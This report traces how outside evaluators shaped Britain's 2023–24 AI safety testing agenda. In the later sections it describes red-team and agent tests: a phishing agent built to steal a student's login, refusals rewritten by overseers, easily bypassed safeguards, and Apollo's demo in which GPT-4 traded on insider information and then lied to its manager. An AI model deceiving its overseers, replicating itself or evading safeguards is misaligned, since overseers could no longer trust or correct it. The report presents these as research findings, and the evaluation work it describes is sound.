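# How outside evaluators influenced which AI risks governments tested in 2023

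## What governments wanted to test in 2023 and why they needed outside help

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, what it tends to do, or how it affects the people who use it. During 2023 several governments decided to run such tests on frontier models, the general-purpose systems that were among the most capable of their time. They had almost no staff who knew how, so they brought in people and tests from outside through contracts, secondments, temporary posts and looser partnerships.

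Many of these borrowed evaluators came from a research community focused on preventing catastrophe. The early government tests also tended to focus on catastrophic risks, namely help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and models acting on their own beyond human control. It is disputed whether the organisations that lent the evaluators caused this focus. Governments could in principle have borrowed researchers who had spent years studying the harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and loss of privacy, instead.

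### The forms an evaluation can take

Testers use the word "evaluation" for quite different activities, which need different skills and very different amounts of time.

The cheapest kind of test is the question set, a fixed list of questions with answers that a person or a computer can mark. The AI Safety Institute (2024), the British state testing body known as AISI, tried language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) on 101 microbiology questions and found that accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. In red-teaming, experts spend time with a model trying to draw out dangerous abilities or break its safeguards. In one British exercise, basic prompting got past the safeguards immediately. In an agent test, evaluators give a model a goal and some tools, such as a web browser, and follow what it does. ARC Evals, a non-profit now called METR, told an agent to steal a volunteer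 student's login details. The agent researched the student and drafted an email, but could not finish setting up an account to send it from.

A bias audit changes one fact about a person and checks whether the system then treats that person differently. AISI told a model about a teenager who liked French and history. The model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time when the parents were affluent and 13% of the time when they were less affluent.

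Uplift studies are slower and harder to run. They measure how much a model improves someone's ability to do a harmful task compared with existing tools such as web search. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models of the day. The core steps were completed by 5.2% of the group with models and 6.6% of the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. By contrast, Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested computer-based work and found that novices with models were about four times as accurate as novices with the internet alone.

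These results are compatible, since answering a hard question about cells and keeping cells alive are separate skills. But they show that findings depend heavily on how a test is designed, and therefore on who designs it. A government team that starts work in June and has to prepare for a summit in November will also struggle to run an eight-week laboratory trial from scratch, so it has good reason to use a test that someone else has already developed.

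The vocabulary was also unsettled. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) compares how leading organisations use "uplift" and finds that their uses contradict one another. The research organisation RAND defines it as any gain in human performance from access to AI. OpenAI has used the word for improvements between versions of a model. AISI used it only for what bad actors might achieve with AI, so in British usage an uplift study was by definition a study of misuse. AISI also acknowledged in February 2024 that the field had "virtually no established standards of best practice", so there were few alternatives to a borrowed test.

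Ease of scoring also affects the choice of tests, regardless of anyone's beliefs about catastrophe. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of government testing bodies, warns that automated marking favours whatever a machine can readily score. A microbiology question with an answer key is easier to mark this way than the slow effect of a chatbot on a lonely user. This does not fully explain the lean towards catastrophic risks, though, because some present-day harms are also easy to score, as in the diplomat test, which produced two percentages.

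### The British starting point

In June 2023, Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had roughly 1,500 civil servants, only one of whom was a frontier AI researcher. He was Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had three years of experience and had paused his doctorate in April to join. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who arrived in June to chair the government's new testing team, gave this account in the Frontier AI Taskforce's *First progress report* (2023).

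Hogarth measured progress by the total years of frontier AI experience on his research team. After eleven weeks the total was over 50. The Frontier AI Taskforce's *Second progress report* (2023) put it at 150 at the end of October. Hogarth (2024), in *Third progress report*, gave 168 for January and called the figure the team's "core KPI", its main performance indicator. By that measure, the department's capacity had grown 56-fold in about seven months. It had 23 technical researchers by then, with an average of roughly seven years' experience each.

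As a measure of whether the state could hold its own in a conversation with an AI company, this was reasonable. As a measure of whether it could test what AI does to people, it was thin. Hogarth did not define in any of the three reports what counted as a year at the frontier, but on any natural reading a lawyer with two decades of discrimination cases would have added nothing to the total. Nor would a labour economist or a specialist in privacy. The case of Rumman Chowdhury, who had led Twitter's team on machine-learning ethics, illustrates the problem. She joined in October to work on social impacts, among other things, and by February she and the institute had agreed to find other ways of collaborating. The count rose over the same months. (Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, took on the societal work, so the post did not stay empty.)

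Hogarth described hiring as the hardest part of the job. "We can't compete on compensation," he wrote, and he offered recruits a public mission instead. He rejected leaving the work to the companies because they would then be "marking their own homework". The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) reported that only a few private organisations were evaluating the most advanced systems, that most of this work took place inside the leading companies, and that no outsider could verify the results. The government therefore turned to the small pool of independent testers.

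It went quickly. The main dates run as follows.

- **November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, later calls it a "Sputnik moment for humanity".
- **April 2023:** The government announces a Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million, according to Computer Weekly's *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members*.
- **June 2023:** Hogarth takes the chair. Several large AI companies promise the government early and deeper access to their models.
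- **7 September 2023:** The team becomes the Frontier AI Taskforce and announces its first outside partners.
- **26 October 2023:** Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, announces a permanent AI Safety Institute.
- **1–2 November 2023:** Britain hosts the first global AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park, and launches AISI.
- **5 February 2024:** Hogarth reports that AISI has begun pre-deployment testing, which means testing models before their developers release them.
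- **9 February 2024:** AISI publishes its approach to evaluations.

The new name in September also narrowed the subject. Hogarth justified it by the risks that more capable systems might bring, and his two examples were software-writing models that could increase cybersecurity threats and biology models that could increase biosecurity threats. Two months later, the department's founding paper for AISI set out a broader list: dual-use capabilities (those with both beneficial and harmful applications), societal impacts such as biased outputs, privacy harms and systemic discrimination, the security of AI systems, and loss of control. On paper, then, the British government wanted to test for both security threats and societal harms.

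### Two research communities and a disputed word

The people who might have done this testing belonged, very roughly, to two camps.

The safety community grew out of philosophical arguments about superintelligent machines, especially those of Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and developed a technical research programme in the 2010s. Its researchers ask whether a model could deceive its overseers, pursue a goal nobody intended, or help somebody cause mass harm. Many have ties to effective altruism, a movement focused on doing the most good with limited resources, which gives high priority to threats to humanity's survival. The ethics community draws on social science, critical theory and applied ethics. Its researchers study discrimination, surveillance, labour conditions and who is responsible for harmful automated decisions. When an AI system causes harm, safety researchers tend to see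 a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers tend to see an institution reproducing an old inequality at greater scale.

That contrast comes from *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, in which Roytburg and Miller (2025) tried to measure how far apart the two communities are. They sorted 6,442 papers from twelve conferences by keyword and mapped who wrote with whom. About 83% of collaborations stayed inside one community. The communities also test differently, with safety researchers relying on red-teaming and ethics researchers on audits of systems in their social setting. The gap looks real, but 51% of authors with at least two papers in the set used vocabulary from both fields. Keywords are a crude way to classify papers, and co-authorship misses people who read each other's work without writing together.

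The subject matter overlaps too. Both communities want to see inside opaque models, one to help people understand decisions that affect them and the other to help overseers catch dangerous behaviour. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers on AI safety and found that much of the work dealt with ordinary faults in current systems, such as poor performance on noisy data. They conclude that people should not equate safety research with existential risk. Their search probably tilted the result somewhat, since it favoured peer-reviewed papers and left out the online forums where much of the discussion of catastrophe takes place.

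"Safety" is therefore a contested label. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) distinguish a broad and a narrow meaning. In the broad sense, AI safety includes any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, including work on bias and privacy. In the narrow sense, it is mainly or only about catastrophic harm from future systems. They argue for the broad meaning and complain that many people in the field profess it while practising the narrow one. They say the distinction matters because the boundary of a discipline helps to decide whom governments treat as its experts. A minister who asks for "AI safety" expertise in the narrow sense will get different people from a minister who asks in the broad sense, and may not know that there was a choice.

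American officials had used "safety" in the broad sense. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) notes that the White House's 2022 blueprint for an AI bill of rights treated discrimination and bias as safety matters, and that Kamala Harris, then vice-president, spoke of "the full spectrum of AI risk" on the first day of the Bletchley summit. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, was still uneasy because Harris's speech tied policy to the idea of "safe AI". Britain's choice of experts had already drawn attention in July 2023, when *AI safety on whose terms?*, a piece in *Science* by the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, mentioned the new British taskforce by name and called the prevailing technical agenda for AI safety inadequate.

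### Three explanations and how to tell them apart

If early government testing did lean towards catastrophic capabilities, meaning model abilities that could contribute to mass harm, there are three main explanations.

The supply explanation is that governments tested certain risks because the available evaluators had tests for them. If so, governments' tests should closely resemble their partners' earlier work, and risks that ministers named but no partner could test should have been delayed or left untested. Governments with different partners should have tested different risks, and the emphasis on those risks should have weakened once a government had its own testers. AISI's published approach gives this explanation some direct support. It describes the first agenda as covering significant and plausible risks for which AISI had in-house capability or could find a partner that did. This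 is close to an admission that the supply of tests shaped the agenda, but significance was also a condition, and any new laboratory starts with what it can do.

The demand explanation is that political leaders, security officials and AI companies already wanted biological and cyber threats tested, and the government chose which organizations to borrow staff from accordingly. If so, officials should have been naming those threats before the outside evaluators arrived. Governments under similar pressure should also have adopted similar tests, even if they borrowed staff from different organizations, and the emphasis on those threats should have lasted or grown stronger after the borrowed staff left.

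According to the capacity-gap explanation, governments tested these risks because no public body could, while other harms already had institutions working on them. The department's founding paper similarly argues that only governments can run evaluations that touch national security, because the work requires very sensitive knowledge. For societal harms, it promised to build on existing British work, including that of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Turing Institute. The explanation holds only if those institutions had the access and staff to test frontier models for bias or psychological injury. If they did not, there was a gap in testing for societal harms too, and the government chose which gap to fill.

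All three accounts can be partly true, and they are sometimes hard to distinguish. A minister may fear a biological attack because an adviser from the safety community described one, in which case the supply of expertise created the demand for it. One person could also be involved in both supply and demand. In June 2023 Rajkumar was the department's only frontier AI researcher and the technology secretary's adviser on AI policy, and he then helped to hire the Taskforce. Britain's testing of models for biological misuse is consistent with all three accounts. Better evidence comes from the order of events, from countries that borrowed expertise elsewhere, and from what AISI tested once it had its own staff.

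## Whom the UK borrowed and which tests they brought

By 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened, the Frontier AI Taskforce had announced eleven outside partners. Its first progress report, on 7 September, listed six. SystemTek's *Frontier AI Taskforce brings in leading technical organisations to research risks* (2023) reported that contracts with three companies followed in October. The Taskforce's second progress report added the last two. In the table, "partnership" means that the Taskforce announced joint work without giving its terms.

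| Partner | Type of body | Risk or task | Form of borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Evals (now METR) | Non-profit evaluator | Models that act and copy themselves without human help | Partnership |
| Redwood Research | Non-profit AI safety lab | Whether people can oversee highly capable models | Partnership |
| Center for AI Safety | Non-profit | Links with the wider scientific community before the summit | Partnership |
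| Apollo Research | AI safety evaluator | Deceptive models and loss of human control | Partnership |
| RAND | Non-profit research organisation | Biological misuse | Partnership |
| Gryphon Scientific | Biosecurity consultancy | Biological misuse | Contract |
| Trail of Bits | Cybersecurity firm | Cyberattack | Contract |
| Faculty | AI company | Ways around a model's safeguards | Contract |
| Advai | AI testing company | Safeguards, or uplift in specialist fields | Contract |
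| Collective Intelligence Project | Non-profit | Social effects of models | Secondment of two co-founders |
| OpenMined | Non-profit | No single risk: software that gives researchers secure access to models | Partnership |

The government described the work of Advai, Gryphon and Faculty in one sentence, so this account of which company did what is partly a guess, and it is least certain for Advai.

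### How many came from the safety community

Four of the eleven organisations exist mainly to prevent catastrophes from advanced AI: ARC Evals, Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and Apollo Research. This is the narrowest count and probably the fairest, because it is based on each organisation's main purpose.

Open Philanthropy, a large funder with roots in effective altruism, supported two more of these organisations. It recommended $6 million for OpenMined in September 2023, according to Good Ventures' *OpenMined — Software for AI Audits*. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* put its support for RAND at $25 million. But RAND has worked for defence departments since the 1940s, so one grant does not make it a safety organisation.

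If the safety community includes everyone who worked on biological misuse, cyberattack, loss of control or safeguards, then nine of the organisations belong to it, all but the Collective Intelligence Project and OpenMined. But this definition assumes what a critic needs to show, that working on these subjects makes an organisation part of the safety community. A cybersecurity company can worry about hackers without having a theory of superintelligence, and Advai grew out of Ministry of Defence contracts, according to the company's own *Frontier AI Taskforce* (Mason-Rutherford, 2023).

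Under any of these definitions, only one partner joined to test how models affect society. At the end of October, Hogarth described the network as covering biosecurity, cybersecurity and deceptive behaviour, which left out that partner's work.

Without the four core safety organisations, the list would still cover biological misuse (Gryphon and RAND), cyberattack (Trail of Bits) and safeguards (Faculty). It would lose nearly all the work on models that act alone, deceive their users or escape oversight. If the safety community steered British testing by supplying the tests, the effect should therefore show up mainly in the tests of autonomy. In biology and cyber, the community would have had to influence testing mostly by persuasion.

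The published contracts fit this reading. Contracts Finder (2023), a government register of public contracts, lists a four-week job for Trail of Bits, worth £164,700, to develop cyber evaluations. It started on 24 July 2023, about six weeks before the Taskforce named any partner. The register lists a second job, for £88,000, in early September. A third, for £406,100, appears in *Impact Assessment of Global Proliferation of AI Cyber Capabilities on National Security* (2023), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

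DSIT awarded that third contract without competition, saying the services could "only be supplied by Trail of Bits". In *AI Safety Research Services* (2023), DSIT gave the same reason for paying Faculty £487,325. In *Creating suites of tasks (‘evals’)* (2024), it also gave this reason for paying £155,012 to Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with roots in effective altruism.

Read literally, these notices are strong evidence for the supply explanation: officials wrote that each test had one possible source. A literal reading is risky, however. Procurement rules let a department skip competition when technical reasons rule it out, so a department in a hurry has every incentive to write that sentence, and DSIT used nearly the same words for three quite different suppliers. (Each notice also gives price as the award criterion and records one bid.)

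More money followed in the winter. Contracts Finder (2024) lists £1,054,475 for Faculty, for work that included jailbreaking (getting round a model's safeguards) and spear-phishing. Trail of Bits received about £256,000 under DSIT's *AI Safety Guardrails Evaluation* (2024), and Contracts Finder (2024) lists £392,487 for Gryphon after an extension. The eight contracts total about £3 million, excluding Advai's contract and Gryphon's first one. Roughly 95% of that total went to three commercial firms, none of them founded to prevent an AI catastrophe. Money is a poor measure of influence, though, because a small non-profit can share its ideas for free.

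### The advisory board and the first staff

Three of the seven original members of the Taskforce's advisory board came from the national security establishment: Anne Keast-Butler, director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ; Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser; and Alex van Someren, chief scientific adviser for national security. The AI researchers were Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner from Montreal, and Paul Christiano, co-founder of the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Matt Clifford, an investor and the prime minister's representative for the summit, was vice-chair. Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges, was there to speak about AI in everyday use.

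Nobody joined the board as a specialist in discrimination, privacy or labour. The closest relevant experience was Collins's earlier civil service work on online harms. Hogarth explained the board's make-up by saying that several frontier risks involved national security, so the choice of members reflected what the state wanted at least as much as what outside researchers offered.

In May 2023, the month before Hogarth took the chair, Bengio and Christiano published *Model evaluation for extreme risks* with researchers from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere. The paper proposed testing whether a model has dangerous capabilities, such as offensive hacking or strong manipulation, and separately whether it tends to use them for harm. The British programme turned out much like this proposal. Because company researchers helped write the paper, the idea could have reached the government through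 the companies as easily as through the board.

Christiano advised both the Taskforce and ARC Evals, a project housed at ARC that the Taskforce took on as a partner. Byline Times' *Inside the UK’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023) reported that he had also been a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy. It also reported that David Krueger, one of the Taskforce's first researchers, had received about $2.3 million from effective-altruist bodies.

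The article is openly hostile to effective altruism, and it documents ties but no instance of either man choosing a test. Still, the conflict-of-interest question was fair. The Taskforce had promised that appointments would follow the department's normal policy, and the department did not reply when Byline Times asked what that meant in practice. The American government later hired Christiano too, as head of AI safety at its own institute, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

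Krueger may have mattered more than anyone on the board, because his job was to help scope the research programme in the run-up to the summit, which put him close to the choice of tests. He was a Cambridge specialist in alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. By February 2024 he had returned to academia and advocacy. Yarin Gal, who became research director while keeping his Oxford post, came from mainstream machine learning. According to the Frontier AI Taskforce, some of the other early recruits had experience at Microsoft or DeepMind. Others came from safety organisations: the academic Center for Human-Compatible AI, and two of the Taskforce's partners, Redwood and the Center for AI Safety.

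Civil servants, however, held many of the management posts. Ollie Ilott, the director, came from the prime minister's private office and had earlier run the Cabinet Office's COVID strategy team. Nate Burnikell, the Taskforce's head of safety, had worked on programmes such as Homes for Ukraine, according to his government biography, and he later set AISI's research strategy. Rajkumar, the adviser who had been the department's only frontier researcher, stayed until August 2024, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024).

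Geoffrey Irving, the best-known safety researcher on AISI's staff, arrived too late to have set its first testing agenda as an employee. He had led an alignment team at Google DeepMind and agreed to join AISI in December 2023, but started only in April 2024, as he recounts in *Reflections on AISI*. AISI had published the agenda two months earlier. Jade Leung is more likely to have influenced it from inside. She joined in October 2023 from OpenAI, where she had led work on governing advanced AI, and by May 2024 she was AISI's chief technology officer.

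### Siddarth, Huang, Chowdhury and Khlaaf

Four people sit badly with the idea that Britain simply imported the safety community's programme.

Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang founded the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that develops new ways of governing powerful technologies. In September 2023, the Taskforce announced them in the same list as ARC Evals and said they would help develop "a range of social evaluations for frontier models". They were to join on secondment, so they would be further inside government than ARC Evals' staff, who would only be "working closely" with the team.

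Siddarth and Huang's influence on the later tests is harder to trace. When the AI Safety Institute described its early tests in February 2024, it named a partner for the cyber work, the safeguards work and each demonstration on autonomous systems. It presented the bias tests as its own, and the first repeated a 2023 study of stereotypes in AI-generated images. Siddarth and Huang may have contributed to these tests without credit, or the in-house team may have done them alone. Either way, the government tested for one societal harm despite the shortage of outside partners in that area.

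On 30 October, Hogarth singled out two recruits, Rumman Chowdhury and Leung. Chowdhury ran Humane Intelligence, which had helped to lead a large public red-teaming event that summer, and her brief covered safety infrastructure and societal impacts. Fourteen weeks later, when Hogarth reported that she and the institute had parted ways, he said she had been appointed as a research director in October, a title the original announcement had not used. He attributed the change "in part" to her other projects but gave no other reason, and his account represents only the institute's side.

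Hogarth announced her departure in the same paragraph as Krueger's, and the same report introduced a research director for societal impacts, the neuroscientist Chris Summerfield, so her leaving is weak evidence that the ethics community lost its place. The kind of societal harm under study does seem to have changed. AISI wrote that month that it would build on its bias work with a particular focus on "psychological and epistemic impacts", meaning effects on people's minds and on what they believe. Those are natural subjects for a cognitive neuroscientist, as discrimination is for someone who had led a machine-learning ethics team. The supply explanation may therefore apply within the societal work too, although AISI could equally have hired Summerfield because it had already chosen those subjects.

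Heidy Khlaaf led the cyber work from Trail of Bits. Cyber was one of the Taskforce's main concerns and the subject of its earliest known evaluation contract. Khlaaf came from an older engineering tradition, the evaluation and verification of software for safety-critical systems, where engineers have to show that a program will not fail dangerously. While at OpenAI, she had also led the safety evaluation of Codex, the company's code-writing model. At Trail of Bits, her firm's experts divided a cyberattack into stages, then into separate tasks, and scored models against experts on each task. This method drew little on arguments about superintelligence.

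### How autonomous replication became a British test

A test can move from a small non-profit to a government agenda in five steps. Researchers start with a theory of how AI could cause great harm. They design tasks that a model would need to be able to do for that harm to be possible. A company then lets them try the tasks on a new model, which gives them a track record. A government that needs tests quickly brings in the testers. Finally, the government gives the subject a permanent team, so the work no longer depends on the people who thought of it. None of this requires lobbying, because each step makes the next one easier.

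Autonomous replication went through all five. ARC Evals used the term for an AI's ability to survive on a cloud server, obtain money and computing power, and use them to make more copies of itself. The group argued on its website that AI systems might come to pursue goals at odds with a thriving civilisation, and that if they could also replicate and resist shutdown, it would be hard to put an upper limit on the damage.

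ARC Evals, run by Beth Barnes, chose its tests based on its view of where the danger lay. In *Crash Testing GPT-4*, an interview with the magazine *Asterisk*, the interviewer noted that her team concentrated on models that might seize power on their own. Barnes wanted someone to check dangerous systems before they had access to the internet.

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) contains the full set of tasks. Under its definition, a system is capable of "autonomous replication and adaptation" if it can make money, turn money into computing power, install and improve itself on new machines, and notice when a strategy is failing and switch to another. The system does not have to be able to steal its own weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because the researchers wanted the threshold to be informative even if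 someone else had already leaked or stolen the model.

No one could safely test directly whether a model could replicate on its own, so the evaluators picked twelve tasks that they thought were easier. A model that fails most of them is presumably a long way from replicating. The tasks range from finding a password in a file system, through setting up a Bitcoin wallet, to stealing a student's login details by email.

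A control program gave the model a goal and a list of possible actions. The model wrote its reasoning and chose an action. The program carried out the action and returned the result to the model for the next step. A human watched and intercepted anything that could do harm outside the test. At the end, a human marked the task as complete, partly complete or not complete.

The researchers built four agents this way, three from versions of GPT-4 and one from Anthropic's Claude, and ran each on all twelve tasks. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. In the phishing attempt that the paper describes at length, the agent researched a different person with the same name as its target.

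Kinniment and colleagues wanted to know what a model could do if it tried, on the view that bad actors might stop it from refusing anyway. The models often refused to do something unethical, so the overseers rewrote the refusals, for example by replacing a sentence declining the task with one promising to make a plan for it. In the phishing run they did this ten times, on about 6% of the agent's actions. This method is sensible for estimating a worst case, but it is weak evidence of how the model treats ordinary users.

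Before the paper came out, OpenAI gave ARC early access to GPT-4 for testing. In the system card, the safety document released with the model in March 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was "probably not yet capable" of replicating and gathering resources on its own. OpenAI called the risk speculative. Barnes wrote that ARC was working with both OpenAI and Anthropic as a third-party evaluator, and agreed that current systems could not yet do serious damage of this kind.

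Six months later, in its first progress report, the Taskforce introduced ARC Evals to the public by citing the group's earlier work with OpenAI and Anthropic. It put the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" in quotation marks and promised to work with the group to assess risks "just beyond the frontier" before the summit. The report gave no price, so the arrangement may have been looser than a contract. At Bletchley, the Taskforce showed the phishing agent and some of ARC Evals' unpublished work.

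By February 2024 AISI had a workstream on autonomous systems. It would test them for, among other things, the ability "to create copies of themselves online", and it planned detailed assessments of autonomous replication. AISI's *Fourth progress report* records that the tests it ran that April included autonomous systems. In July 2025 DSIT awarded a £5 million contract, *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025), to Rethink Priorities UK, one of eighteen bidders. Suppliers were no longer scarce, as DSIT had said they were in 2023, but the government was still buying this kind of test.

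This is the best evidence for the supply explanation in the British case. The phrase, the tasks and the testers all came from one organisation, and government documents repeat the phrase. Hogarth did not include autonomy in the examples he used to justify the Taskforce's new name, and his first progress report mentions it only in the paragraph about ARC Evals.

ARC Evals did not have to persuade Prime Minister Sunak that AI might be dangerous, because he had heard that from others. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) quotes him telling a London conference in June 2023 that AI pioneers were warning of "the most extreme risks of all". ARC Evals turned this vague fear into twelve tasks that a small team could run.

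Some partners also advised the government directly. Apollo Research studies deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its designers' goals but does not. On 11 October 2023, it published *Recommendations For The Next Stages Of The Frontier AI Taskforce*, which urged the Taskforce to focus on national security and systemic risk and to fund outside evaluators. By 30 October, Apollo was an official partner.

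The sequence probably wasn't as bad as it looks. Hogarth had linked the Taskforce to national security in September, before the advice appeared, and by the end of October he described the work with Apollo as already under way. Apollo's list of subjects also included misinformation and political persuasion. The government adopted Apollo's test but not its most ambitious proposal, that the Taskforce should become a regulator with power over licences. AISI stated in February that it was not a regulator.

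### What AISI admitted about its scope

AISI's agenda of February 2024 included only significant and plausible risks for which it could establish "in-house capability or partner with those that have it". Even a grave risk was left off if neither AISI nor a partner could evaluate it. AISI acknowledged that such risks existed and promised to build the capacity to work on them over time.

By the British government's own account, the availability of testers limited what it tested. Specialisation tightened that limit. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* points out that different AI risks need different expertise, with METR concentrating on replication and Apollo on deception. A government that took on either organisation therefore also got its focus on a particular risk.

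The admission leaves open whether the testers chose the agenda. AISI could have decided to study loss of control and then looked for METR, or it could have met METR and then decided to study loss of control. For cyber, the choice of subject more likely came first. DSIT was paying Trail of Bits for cyber evaluations within weeks of Hogarth's arrival, which suggests it already had the subject in mind. For autonomous replication, it is at least as plausible that the evaluator came first, because the test existed before the Taskforce did.

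The condition also doesn't explain why there was so little work on present-day harms. Societal impacts met it and received a workstream. AISI also had some control over what expertise it could call on, since it doubled its partners from 11 to 22 between the end of October and early February. Hogarth said the new partners he named, Fuzzy Labs, Pattern Labs and FutureHouse, would help build the evaluations. If AISI could recruit that quickly, it could also have looked for specialists in discrimination or privacy. A shortage of testers is a good explanation for what the Taskforce could show at Bletchley after four months, but a weaker one for the agenda published three months later.

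In the same passage, AISI gave other reasons for the agenda. It wrote that it had set priorities after "engagement across industry and academia", which leaves out civil society, where many of the people who study present-day harms work. It also wrote that pre-deployment testing would focus on areas where it could add most value, which is the capacity-gap explanation in brief. The passage doesn't name the risks AISI set aside, which makes it harder to judge how much the supply of testers mattered compared with these reasons.

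## What the UK tested by early 2024, and who ran the tests

The Frontier AI Taskforce had to have work ready to show at the Bletchley summit. In late October 2023 it promised 10-minute demonstrations on four areas of risk: misuse, societal harm, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. A week after the summit, Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative, told MPs that a presentation of the new work had opened each roundtable, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). Societal harm was one of the four areas, a bigger share than it had among the Taskforce's partners, where one organisation in eleven worked on it.

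Officials acknowledged that the work was rough. Emran Mian, the senior civil servant who gave evidence beside Clifford, told the committee that much of it had not been peer reviewed. The AI Safety Institute had wanted to show a mixed audience what current models could do and what the next ones might do. When it published summaries in February 2024, it warned that the purpose had been "not to present robust evaluations research". Some of the material was the partners' own research, some was joint work, and some came from inside government.

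### Cyberattack, web search and microbiology

The Taskforce wanted to know whether a language model could help a beginner carry out a cyberattack. Trail of Bits scored models against experts on tasks such as finding a weakness in software or getting data out of a network. It concluded that existing models might let a novice do more, or work faster, on a limited number of tasks.

The scores depended on the judgement of cyber experts, and nobody measured what people could do without a model. This is a serious gap when the question is how much a model helps novices (its "uplift"), because comparing a model with experts shows only how capable the model is. A model might perform half as well as an expert on some task and still add nothing, because a beginner with a search engine already does as well. Or a model that seems weak to an expert might greatly help someone who knows nothing.

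In AISI's most concrete example from the cyber research, testers asked a model to invent a person for a simulated social network, the kind of fake account that could spread disinformation. The persona was highly convincing, and AISI judged that someone could produce thousands more with very little effort.

A separate comparison with web search came closer to measuring uplift. AISI found that models and search engines often gave users broadly the same information, though models were sometimes faster. Models had an advantage in a few uses because they could coach users and help them troubleshoot. But they were frequently wrong, which could leave a novice worse off. AISI published no figures for this comparison and did not name a partner or say which harmful tasks it covered. The work may have concerned biology, for which the Taskforce had brought in RAND and Gryphon Scientific, but AISI mentioned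 neither in its summaries.

AISI's own research team produced the only numerical biological result, the rise from about 5% to 60% on 101 microbiology questions over two years. AISI used the trend to argue that future models would probably be much more capable in the areas it worried about.

The result is hard to dismiss as evidence of fast progress, but it does not by itself show that the models are dangerous. AISI did not publish the questions, name the models or report how a microbiologist would have scored, so 60% might be the score of a weak student or a competent professional. A correct answer about microbes also does not show whether the person asking could use it to do harm.

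Faculty, the AI company working on safeguards, found that people with fairly little skill could get past the protections on leading models.

### Demonstrations of losing control

The material on autonomous systems came from METR (the former ARC Evals), Apollo Research and Redwood Research.

METR's contribution included the phishing agent, whose only input was an instruction to steal a volunteer student's login details. The agent failed to set up an email account or finish a fake university website, and the website would have been fairly unconvincing even if finished. AISI concluded that an agent with the right setup could make and follow a plan, but that current models got stuck too often to count as fully autonomous.

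AISI also wrote that the agent needed "minimal intervention" from the human watching it. This seems inconsistent with the ten refusals that overseers rewrote, according to METR's own paper, but the two accounts may describe different runs.

Apollo's demonstration of deception used a text-only simulation in which GPT-4, OpenAI's model, managed shares for an invented company. The agent knew that insider trading was illegal. One simulated employee warned it that the company might go bankrupt, and another passed on a tip about an unannounced merger. The agent bought the shares in 70% of runs. When its manager asked whether it had known about the merger, it frequently lied, after reasoning in a private notepad that it was better not to admit the trade. Apollo Research's *Our research on strategic deception presented at the UK’s AI Safety Summit* (2023) adds that the team varied the amount of pressure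 on the agent.

The 70% rate applies to one scenario, which Apollo had gone looking for. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, said so in the BBC's *AI bot capable of insider trading and lying, say researchers*. He found it "a little bit soothing" that such cases were hard to find, and said the model was not plotting and its behaviour was "more of an accident". AISI also cautioned that a single example could not show how likely such behaviour was in real use. The demonstration did show that a model could deceive its user without being told to. That was worth showing to ministers, provided they did not mistake 70% for the share of AI traders that would break the law.

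Redwood's demonstration suggested that a weaker AI system would often miss flaws in a stronger system's work.

### Two tests of bias

For the session on societal harm, AISI studied two kinds of bias. "Representative" bias is about how a system portrays groups of people, and "allocative" bias is about whether it steers them towards different opportunities.

AISI tested how image generators portray people by repeating a 2023 experiment by Bianchi and colleagues. That study found that the models produced stereotypes when a prompt included a character trait or another description of a person, and that they could exaggerate a stereotype even where the real statistics for different groups were similar. AISI ran the same prompts on newer and more varied models, both open and closed. It kept the first 12 images from each model so that testers could not pick out the worst ones.

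The newer models drew better pictures but showed the same bias. In some cases the prompt "a poor white person" still produced mostly non-white faces. AISI did not report how often this happened, and 12 images per model is a small sample, but on this evidence the problem had not disappeared as the technology improved.

The test of opportunities was new. AISI wrote profiles of teenagers with various academic interests, hobbies and personalities, then changed the teenager's sex or the parents' occupations, which stood in for social class. The model played the teenager's friend, as some commercial apps do, and recommended a main career based on what it had learned during the friendship. AISI chose careers because they lead to different earnings, so a biased recommendation could plausibly cost someone money, a more tangible harm than many earlier bias tests had measured.

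In the published example, the model recommended careers for a teenager who liked French and history. It recommended diplomat 93% of the time when the teenager's parents were affluent and 13% when they were less affluent. For historian, the main alternative, the figures were 4% and 74%.

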